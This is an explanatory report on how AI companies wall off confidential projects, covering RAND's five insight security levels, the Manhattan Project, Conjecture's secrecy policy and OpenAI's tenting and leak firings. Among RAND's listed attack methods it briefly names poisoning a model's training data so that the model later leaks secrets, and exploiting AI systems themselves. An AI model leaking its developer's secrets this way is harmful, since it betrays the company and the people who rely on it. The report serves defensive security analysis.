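# How AI companies wall off confidential projects from rivals, partners and their own staff

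## What AI companies keep secret, and from whom

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep some of their projects secret from competitors, from business partners and from most of their own employees. They do it with firewalls: rules and technical controls that stop information passing from one project, team or company to another. (The network device of the same name is something else.)

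While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1 in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (2025), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, says the policy was called "tenting". Employees had to refuse to discuss o1 with uncleared colleagues, even those who might have had an idea that would help. Companies restrict information this way because each additional person who knows a secret could mention it at a party, take it to a new job or sell it, and the leak can't be undone once a competitor has the information.

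### Five kinds of secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a model in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The size makes the weights easier to protect, because no one can memorize them and a company can keep them on secured machines, watch those machines and limit how fast data leaves them. The weights leak when an intruder, or an employee with access, copies the file. A company that sells the use of a model also has to run copies in the data centres that serve customers, so it has to guard the weights in more than one place.

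An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. It may concern how to train a model, improve it after its main training, or run it faster. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a sentence. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

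Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors published it, but if they had kept it secret, one overheard phone call could have given it away. An insight also tends to exist in several forms at once. The same training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and the memory of the people who devised it, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people talking. Outsiders can infer some insights from the finished product, as they could the general idea of a reasoning model, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace they can detect.

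A thief who steals a model's weights can immediately run and adapt the model without doing any research, and may also learn some of the techniques used to make it. A stolen insight doesn't provide a model, but it can improve every model trained with it afterwards, provided the thief or a buyer has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before publication could have made any language model they trained far more usable.

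Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose techniques are a year behind needs about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^(12/8)) for the same result. This gives a rough measure of what is at stake when companies keep their techniques secret. However, researchers published much of that progress, and the figure is a poor guide to what any one company's secrets are worth.

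Training data is the text, images, code and worked examples from which a model learns. Stealing all of it would mean copying a great many files from a company's servers. A list of the sources a company chose, or its recipe for cleaning them, is short enough to leak by word of mouth, as an insight can. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why data would not run short. Amodei answered that there were many sources and declined to go into details. Outside firms that write or label examples keep part of the data on their own machines, so it can leak without anyone accessing the AI company's systems.

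Unreleased results and plans, such as a test score, a launch date or a decision to hold a model back, are short pieces of information that sit in chat threads, slides and the memories of everyone who was at the meeting. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 (Gizmodo, *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*), recalled that the press regularly broke news the company had not yet announced to its own staff (Windows Central, *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models still inside the two companies. The sources said that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. A company that screens its staff for debts or foreign ties will not find people who leak as a warning rather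 than for money.

The remaining kind of secret belongs to customers and partners. Customers type unpublished research, source code and business plans into AI products, and partners hand over documents under contract. The company keeps this material, which may be a paragraph or a whole code base, in logs and shared folders. Customers fear that it will leak from the systems that serve them to the company's own researchers, who might profit from reading it. Even a brief look can be enough for that, and it is hard to prove afterwards that no researcher saw the material.

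### Whom the walls keep out

Foreign states have the most money and patience. Amodei told Patel in 2023, when Anthropic had about 150 people, that a state which made stealing its weights a top priority "would succeed". He said Anthropic aimed to make an attack cost more than training a model from scratch, but was not there yet. In March 2025 he still thought spies were almost certainly targeting AI companies, and was asking the US government to help. Criminals want something they can sell or hold to ransom, so most would probably prefer a weight file to a training trick that only a few dozen organisations could use. RAND's researchers sort attackers by skill into five classes and describe a level of protection against each.

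Rival companies can learn secrets by hiring people who know them or by studying products on sale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT, using a technique called distillation. An internal firewall can't prevent distillation, because the answers come from a public product. Yet the episode reportedly sped up OpenAI's restrictions on its own staff (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

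Other parties already have some access. Investors and cloud providers run some of the machines, suppliers produce some of the data, and outside evaluators examine models for danger. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. Employees who leave remember what they learned. Companies also keep secrets from current employees whom nobody suspects of anything but who have no use for the information.

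Security staff use the term insider risk for the danger that people with legitimate access will leak or steal secrets, including through carelessness. RAND's researchers consulted twenty experts, who rated attacks through people and sloppy company procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, though these ratings are opinions and not a count of incidents. Aschenbrenner's more lurid essay alleges that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, staff gossiped at San Francisco parties, and a passer-by could look through the office windows. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI but was hardly a neutral witness. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher.

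### Need-to-know and least privilege

Need-to-know is the rule that people get access only to the information their work requires, whatever their seniority. A junior engineer who runs a project's experiments is given access to it, while a vice-president with no part in the project is not. Least privilege is the same rule applied to what an account can do on a computer system. Someone who tests a model, for example, needs permission to send it questions but not to copy its weights. A company applies both rules by dividing its secrets into compartments. Each compartment is a defined body of information with an access list, which names the people who may see it.

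A list has no effect unless a person or a program checks it. An OpenAI employee who declines to talk about o1 is following a rule that depends on people. Such a rule is easy to set and covers what people say and remember, which no program can control, but it fails whenever someone forgets it or trusts a friend. Software can enforce other rules, such as limits on access. French-Owen recalled that some of OpenAI's workspaces on Slack, the office chat program, opened only to people with the right permissions, and that the company closely guarded those with revenue and spending figures.

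Access checks can be much finer than that. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), which deals with government systems, recommends tagging every document, and every fragment that an AI system might retrieve, with its compartments and access list, so that the software can check each request. The usual alternative, a separate store for each level of secrecy, duplicates data and loses context. Software of this kind applies the same rules to everyone, regardless of seniority or urgency. But it protects only what is in the system, and it can't stop an authorised person from passing on what they have read.

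By 2023, Anthropic was compartmentalizing what it calls compute multipliers, design changes that make training more efficient. Amodei told Patel that only the people who needed each multiplier knew about it, so that very few could leak them all, though more could leak one. If everybody in a company of 1,000 knows every secret, Amodei said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy as well.

A toy calculation shows how compartments affect the risk of leaks. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of everyone else. If all 1,000 employees know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If 30 people know it, the chance is about 3%. (Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough.) But if a company has twenty such secrets, each known to a different 30 people,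 the chance that at least one leaks within the year is still about 45%. Compartments therefore do more to limit what a single leaker can reveal than to prevent leaks altogether. The calculation also overstates their protection against a spy service, which would seek out the 30 people who know a secret rather than choose targets at random.

### The Manhattan Project

The wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb kept its work in separate compartments. Strict rules covered uranium research from June 1940, and General Leslie Groves, who later commanded the project, kept production workers ignorant of what their plants were for, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Edward Condon, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in April 1943, complaining that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back",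 according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*. The physicist Leo Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, charged that from the autumn of 1940 the rules had reduced contact between two groups at Columbia University, one working on fission and the other on separating uranium isotopes. By his account, his group had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that the separated isotope would allow a lightweight bomb. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from British physicists, who were free to talk to one another. Szilard was a party to the quarrel, and admitted that nobody could say which inventions the rules had prevented. Secrecy also saved time, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, won a partial exception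 for a weekly staff colloquium. Groves allowed it for the sake of morale but forbade discussion there of other laboratories' work or production schedules.

The Soviet Union penetrated the Manhattan Project, but Germany and Japan never did. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time and passed on secrets, each unaware that the other two were spying, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. In 2019, declassified files revealed a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Most of the project's spies volunteered out of political conviction, not for money. The department's historians think that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Oppenheimer's colloquium can't account for all the leaks, because Soviet sources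 also reported on gaseous diffusion, a separation process, and on the reactor work in Canada. A stricter access list would not have stopped Fuchs, a theoretical physicist who needed much of what he gave away for his job. Closer vetting might have, but Groves put speed first in deciding whom to clear. Most of the leaks that the project's investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance rather than spying.

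An AI company's walls, like Groves's, can be judged by whether they hold and how much they hinder the work. Break-ins and leaks show where walls failed, but this evidence is lopsided, because thefts end up in court and in the newspapers while successful walls leave nothing to report. The harm to the work is harder to see, and includes delay, duplicated effort and mistakes that someone in the next compartment would have caught.

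## RAND's five levels of protection for AI know-how

On 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a RAND study of how an AI company could keep its techniques secret. They call it the first systematic roadmap for doing so. Its central idea is that a company should divide its algorithmic insights into compartments, and separate those compartments more strictly if it expects stronger attackers.

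The study extends *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) had already applied those levels to algorithmic secrets, but mainly to predict how secure the leading American and Chinese AI projects would be. Brass-Gershovich's team wanted to specify what a company would have to do to protect such secrets.

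An insight security level (ISL) is a set of measures that should stop one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL3 also does everything in ISL1 and ISL2, and it protects its weights to a suitable standard. Each level describes what a company would probably need to do to keep a given insight from a given kind of attacker, but the researchers take no position on which insights deserve protection. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

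### Attackers and their methods

The study sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | ISL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | ISL2 |
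| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | ISL3 |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | ISL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | ISL5 |

RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher with a login but no million-dollar budget, in class 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 ones. The promised protection is weaker at the top level. A company at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas a company at ISL5 "could plausibly" claim that it stops most of them. These definitions are unchanged from the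 2024 report, and the number of people involved is a less useful measure of an attack once attackers can give some of the work to AI agents.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then list 44 ways of stealing an insight, in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, steal logins, break the access controls or bypass them. An attacker can also exploit the AI systems themselves, tap or eavesdrop on networks and rooms, or use physical access to equipment. The other two categories cover people, whom an attacker can bribe, blackmail, seduce or plant, and suppliers.

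Thirty-eight of the 44 attack methods also apply to weights. The six new ones are looking over someone's shoulder, watching a building from outside, planting a camera or microphone inside it, drawing a researcher out in conversation, getting secrets from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of these would be hopeless for stealing a file of several terabytes, but they can work for an idea that fits on a whiteboard. In trials at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, testers who looked at screens and desks captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

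### What twenty experts can establish

The ratings behind the levels come mostly from a two-day workshop that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could feasibly use each method, and whether defences could counter it. The researchers pooled the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the attackers' perceived strength with that of the defences. The resulting "gap scores" suggested where a draft level was too weak or too strong, and the team adjusted the levels to match.

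Experts judged some methods feasible even for a class 1 amateur, including using exposed passwords and keys, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, tampering with open-source software and learning secrets from former employees. These attacks take little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's lapses. The experts thought the two weakest classes would find it much harder to tamper with hardware before delivery, which takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

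An exercise like this is useful for finding methods that a software engineer would overlook and for showing where people from different trades agree. Three of the participants specialised in human espionage and three in hardware, which helps to explain why the list covers honey traps and bugged rooms as well as hacking. But the researchers did not test any level by attacking a company that had adopted it, so the word "likely" is not based on a measured success rate.

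The scale has another problem. If a high score reflects the share of experts who answered yes, it measures how much they agreed, not how easy an attack is. An attack that all twenty thought barely feasible would then outscore one that twelve thought trivial and eight impossible. Readers can't check for such cases because the study refers them to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains none. The workshop's rules also kept remarks anonymous, which encourages frank talk but hides whose experience informed each view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the levels as a rough tool and warn companies against using them as a compliance checklist.

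### One question about a training recipe

To show how compartments would work, the researchers imagine a company called FrontierOrg. Its training team has developed a recipe that brings a model to a given capability with far less computing power than competitors need, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen works on a different team and must decide what training data to prioritise next. For that she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but not the recipe itself.

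If FrontierOrg has no compartments and few security rules, Chen asks on Slack. A colleague pastes the whole recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A thief could then steal it from her laptop or through any one of those people's accounts. Nobody can tell afterwards how many copies exist, because the company keeps no record of who opened what.

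**ISL1.** The company now has basic security hygiene. Staff need a second proof of identity to log in, communications are private, and monitoring software checks laptops and servers for intruders. Test versions of models stay off the public internet, and confidentiality agreements explicitly cover insights. None of this limits what an employee may read. Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe, as anyone else at the company could. An attacker who gets into her account can get the recipe too, along with the other teams' secrets.

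**ISL2** introduces need-to-know as a habit, without formal compartments. Only the training team and people with a specific need can open the training team's repository, so Chen asks her manager, who approaches the head of that team, who sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who gets into Chen's account now gets her own team's files and the summary, but not the recipe.

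This is the largest improvement in the example against an attack through Chen's account, and it is cheap. Most of the other ISL2 measures are also routine: encrypted disks, a ban on sending secrets by text message or personal email, a proper exit procedure for departing staff, and protection for whistleblowers. The weak point is the judgement of the team head, who might find it quicker on a busy day to send the whole recipe. ISL2 has little to prevent that.

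**ISL3.** Software now enforces the boundary. FrontierOrg documents what each compartment contains and who may enter it, and gives each a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents. The recipe is in ALPINE, and Chen's team works in SUMMIT. The key that matches codewords to contents is also secret. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and the company's login system admits only those on its access list. File labels determine where the computer may copy each file, so syncing one to an unapproved cloud drive fails.

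After the compartment's owner approves a transfer, a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. Chen never sees the ALPINE documents themselves. The summary goes through a channel that logs it, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

An attacker who controls Chen's account, or the whole of SUMMIT, gets the summary and SUMMIT's own secrets, much the same as at ISL2. But the attacker will find it harder to get more by asking, because using Chen's identity to request material from one compartment after another would leave a trail, and the pattern of requests would set off an alarm.

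Employees start to notice the security at this level. They can't use their own devices for AI research, plug in USB drives or freely take screenshots. Security staff check their desks at random, and software learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. The researchers consider ISL3 feasible for an ordinary company, since defence contractors already do about as much. AI companies may still fall short of it, however. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper that proposes new institutions for governing AI, they did not meet the third of RAND's security levels at that time.

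**ISL4.** Someone who controls the company's central systems might still get past ISL3's walls. At ISL4, each compartment therefore has its own encryption keys, and the operating system enforces the separation between compartments, even for privileged users. It also tracks secret files. When Chen writes a memo that draws on ALPINE's summary, the system marks the memo too and stops her from saving it to an unapproved location.

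The summary reaches her only after two authorised ALPINE staff approve the transfer. This control, called two-party authorization, prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Her copy carries a unique mark, so if it turns up at a competitor, FrontierOrg can trace it to a particular transfer, recipient and date. The company may also give each group a different, slightly altered recipe and watch for one of them to appear outside.

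An attacker with complete control of every SUMMIT server could learn a little about ALPINE, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the attacker would learn nothing. The attacker would have the summary and any memo Chen based on it, and a careful account of how a recipe responds to different data could help an expert guess the recipe.

At ISL4, employees need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They must take holidays, partly so that a stand-in may notice something wrong, and guards may search their bags when they leave work. Secure areas have no Wi-Fi. The company bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, since sending data to those servers is one of several ways an assistant could leak secrets to people not on the access list.

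**ISL5.** At the highest level, ALPINE and SUMMIT have separate buildings, staff and suppliers. The buildings are shielded to keep in stray radio signals from the equipment, and nobody works in both compartments. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her question through an administrative office whose staff can see that a request exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. The summary then goes by removable drive to a fixed handover point. Two people must be present for the transfer, and staff wipe the drive afterwards.

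An attacker who gets into Chen's account again gets the summary, but finds no network connection to ALPINE. To obtain the recipe, the attacker would have to recruit someone who works there or break into the building. Every other compartment would require a new operation, so stealing everything gets harder as the number of compartments grows. This level of protection requires staff to give up remote work and much of their freedom to travel. They may also need a government security clearance, and may even have to live on site. The company makes no exceptions, even when a system is down.

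From ISL2 onwards, Chen receives much the same information, and the extra measures are meant to stop her, or anyone using her name, from getting more. But the example covers only an attacker who comes in through SUMMIT. At ISL2 or ISL3, someone who took over an ALPINE researcher's account would probably get the recipe, because that researcher needs it for work. The two-person rules at ISL4 can stop one account from opening the most sensitive files, but a person who helped to devise the recipe would still remember it and could pass it on, as Klaus Fuchs did with secrets from his own work on the atomic bomb.

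The example may also understate how much the walls hinder work in practice. Chen knows what to ask, and a single summary answers her question. If it omitted a detail, she would have to go through the procedure again. Some useful questions would occur only to a person who knew both the recipe and the data, so nobody would ask them. Szilard made the same complaint about the two groups at Columbia. The researchers don't estimate how long each version of the transfer would take.

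### How much one leak exposes

The earlier toy calculation, which is not RAND's, assumes that each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year. On that assumption, the yearly risk of a leak falls from 63% if 1,000 people know the secret to about 5% (1 − 0.999^50) if a compartment limits it to 50.

If the company instead divides its secrets equally among ten compartments, each with a different 50 people, the chance that at least one of those 500 people leaks in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. But a single leak exposes only a tenth of the secrets, so the company's expected loss in a year falls from 63% of its secrets to about 5%. Part of this fall comes from telling fewer people. The expected loss would be 39% if the same 500 people all knew everything, and dividing the secrets accounts for the rest.

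The assumption that compartments leak independently is weak, and it makes them look safer than they are. Real leaks have common causes. A round of layoffs or a quarrel over safety can make many people readier to talk at the same time, and one stolen administrator's account may open several compartments. If leaks were independent, the chance of losing all ten compartments in the same year would be less than one in ten trillion. If there were even a 1% chance a year of a shared failure exposing everything, it would be about 1%.

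Senior staff create the same problem. If the same 20 executives and engineers belonged to all ten compartments, the chance that at least one of them would leak in a year would be about 2%, and that person could leak the contents of all ten. Several of RAND's more burdensome measures address such shared weaknesses. Separate keys limit what a stolen administrator's account can open, and the ISL5 rule against belonging to two compartments keeps any one person from having access to them all. RAND's researchers admit that this rule suits AI research badly, because the work often requires combining ideas from several areas.

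The 0.1% is also made up, and walling off a project might change the true figure. A leaker is easier to find among 50 people than among 1,000, which should deter some people from leaking. But resentment at being shut out or watched could make others more likely to leak.

### Agreement on compartments, disagreement on their price

The experts agreed strongly that insights need to be compartmentalized, and overwhelmingly that insiders and human espionage are among the main dangers. They also largely agreed on the contents of ISL1 and ISL2, which is unsurprising because those levels consist mostly of standard practice. The consensus on compartments is more significant because the experts who shared it work in quite different fields.

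The experts did split by background over physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms, shielded buildings and protection against stray signals were necessary or worth the money. Most from intelligence thought these measures were essential against a state. Two examples lend some support to the intelligence experts' view. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a bag of chips by measuring how sound made the bag vibrate.

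These cases show that the attacks are possible, but not that anyone has used them against an AI company. A state has no reason to use them if it can buy a password or hire a former employee. Shielding is worth its cost only after a company has closed these easier ways in, which supports the order of RAND's levels. That is not a reason for a company facing a class 5 attacker to skip shielding.

The experts disagreed most over measures that would badly hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. They disputed few of the facts. Both sides generally accepted that strong security would be very disruptive and that it was needed to stop a state. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

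*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, lists ways strict security would slow AI researchers down. They would face delays before running experiments or using certain tools, and would have to wait for someone to unlock their workspace after a false alarm. They might be unable to export large results in case these revealed too much about a model's weights, which would make it harder to study how models work internally. They would also have to limit their use of the newest AI models to speed up their own work, and would lose more by doing so as those models improve. At many government sites, staff can't bring in personal devices or use Slack or Zoom. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that similar rules would severely affect AI companies' ability to recruit and keep people, as well as the speed of their research.

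All of this is plausible but unmeasured. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, listed the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open question in the same month as RAND's workshop. The workshop was poorly placed to answer it because only one of the twenty participants was an expert in AI research, which the strictest rules would disrupt.

Some rough arithmetic, again not RAND's, suggests why people who accept the same facts could still reach opposite conclusions about strict walls. Suppose a company's secret techniques put it a year ahead of its rivals, and the strictest walls would slow its research by three months each year. Counting only the lead, the walls are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of losing that year's advantage by more than 25 percentage points. That is possible at a company where everyone knows everything, with its 63% chance of a leak, but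 not at one where simple need-to-know has already cut the risk to 5%.

The calculation changes if foreign agencies are trying to get in, because the starting risk may then be far above 5%. It also changes if a theft would harm people outside the company. A company that considers only its own lead will tend to choose weaker protection than a government would want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights could make it easier for non-experts to develop dangerous capabilities, although they regard it as an open question whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society.

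Companies can't wait until a secret proves valuable to choose its level of protection. Secure buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange, while an insight may give its owner an advantage for anywhere from a few weeks to several years. Rivals might discover the secret before the protections are ready, so the company has to justify the expense by what it expects to discover later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might ever need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning for them now, even if they never build them.

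## Rules for secret projects at Conjecture and OpenAI

In 2022 Conjecture, a small London company that worked on AI safety, published its internal rules for secret projects almost in full. OpenAI has not published its rules, which outsiders know mostly from newspaper reports citing unnamed people. OpenAI keeps projects secret to stay ahead of its competitors and protect its technology from foreign states. Conjecture, by contrast, feared that its research might reveal ways to speed up everyone's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, before anyone knew how to make it safe. It called such findings infohazards.

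### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture argued that "trust does not scale", using the example of a group of 30 people. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. With individual chances of 95%, the group's chance falls to 21%, and with 90% it falls to 4%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That is a fair conclusion at 95% or 90%, but too strong at 99%.

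Conjecture therefore put every project into one of three classes.

| Class | Who may know | How someone new learns of it | How the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list, who may include outsiders | Members discuss the newcomer; a coordinator settles objections and has a veto | Becomes private if every member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organisation | A member briefs someone from a listed group, then informs colleagues | Becomes public if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree |
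| Public | Anyone | No procedure | Can become secret if the coordinator agrees, though people who already know it can't unlearn it |

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Three colleagues were in line to succeed him in the role. For each new project, Leahy and the project's lead discussed what it covered, who already knew about it and what had been written down before agreeing on its class. If the project was secret or private, they drew up an access document listing the people who knew about it and any facts that members could share more widely. Everything written about the project had to go into a folder that only people on the list could open.

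Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could justify refusing. New technical projects that might conceivably make AI more capable were secret by default. Lifting the secrecy was harder, because a single member could block it. Publication also needed the approval of trusted outsiders, and Conjecture was still asking candidates whether they would serve when it released the policy. These reviewers would have needed to know the secret to judge it, so every attempt to publish would have begun by telling more people. The rules favored secrecy, which suited Conjecture's belief that it could never take back a mistaken release but could later publish something it had been wrong to withhold.

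Where possible, Conjecture applied its secrecy rules to whole projects and code repositories rather than to individual details, because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would hide some harmless material too.

The policy came with worked examples for staff. In one, an employee is having coffee with an outside researcher who mentions a clever idea close to one of Conjecture's secret projects, and the two may never meet again. The employee may listen but not share the secret in return, because letting the researcher in on it takes time. Conjecture called the delay "a feature and not a bug". Employees could tell outsiders that secret projects existed, and if asked directly, they were to be open about following a secrecy policy. But a list of best practices advised that it was usually safer to talk about other work and not hint at secrets at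 all. Conjecture also warned against bragging to romantic partners, since every colleague would then have to worry about everyone else's partner.

By default, project members were to share secrets aloud rather than in writing. This is close to the opposite of RAND's third level, where every transfer goes through a channel that logs it. Speaking creates fewer copies to steal, but after a leak, investigators have no record of what was shared.

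Conjecture would immediately fire anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior executives. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would decide, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes, particularly in the first few months, because it wanted people to report them quickly.

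Conjecture openly acknowledged limits to what it could enforce. It designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left defence against spies to other rules. If a partner organisation leaked, the only sanction was damage to its reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in a field as small as AI safety. The company had no reliable way to hire discreet people, because most people don't know in advance how well they will keep a secret. It also expected secrecy itself to cause leaks, because people who felt isolated by a secret project would be more likely to talk. Most of its staff were young immigrants who socialised largely by talking to colleagues about work. Conjecture considered adding a trusted friend to each project, who would know its outline but not its details, but declined to promise this.

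Conjecture's policy is roughly level 2 on RAND's scale, with the written access lists of level 3. Leahy's access to everything is the kind of weakness that level 5 removes by barring anyone from belonging to two compartments. Conjecture wanted one person to know about all of its work, including the projects it had chosen not to pursue.

Conjecture meant to review the policy every quarter, but it seems never to have published a revised version or a count of secrets kept and lost. In early 2023 the company turned to a research programme it called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. The policy is therefore good evidence of what a small, worried company thought it could ask of its staff, but not of whether they complied.

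### An intrusion and two dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI staff were worried about its security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five unnamed people who said senior leaders and the board had been warned that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some of the staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

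In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. *The New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in 2023 but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The episode shows that securing the systems that hold the models does little to protect algorithmic insights that employees discuss in chat.

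OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Information reported this based on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

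In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had earlier received a formal warning for giving board members a memo that called the company's security badly inadequate, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

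Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because both sides may be describing the same document accurately. Aschenbrenner saw sharing it as an ordinary request for comments, but it could be a leak if the planning date was confidential. Under Conjecture's rules, the people who knew the secret could have checked a written access document to see whether they had agreed to share the date. They could also have seen how the company reached its verdict, though the rest of the staff could not.

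In a similar dispute in 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek. Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that the three had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety group. A company that dismisses critics for leaking may have a good case, but its remaining employees can't easily tell whether it is retaliating unless it shows them the evidence.

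### How tenting worked

OpenAI developed its reasoning model o1 under tenting and gave it the code name Strawberry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays the *Financial Times* report of July 2025. Employees who joined the project were "read in", an intelligence-agency term for being formally admitted to a secret, and members had to check that a colleague had been read in before discussing the project with them. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI walled off even senior staff from one another according to their projects.

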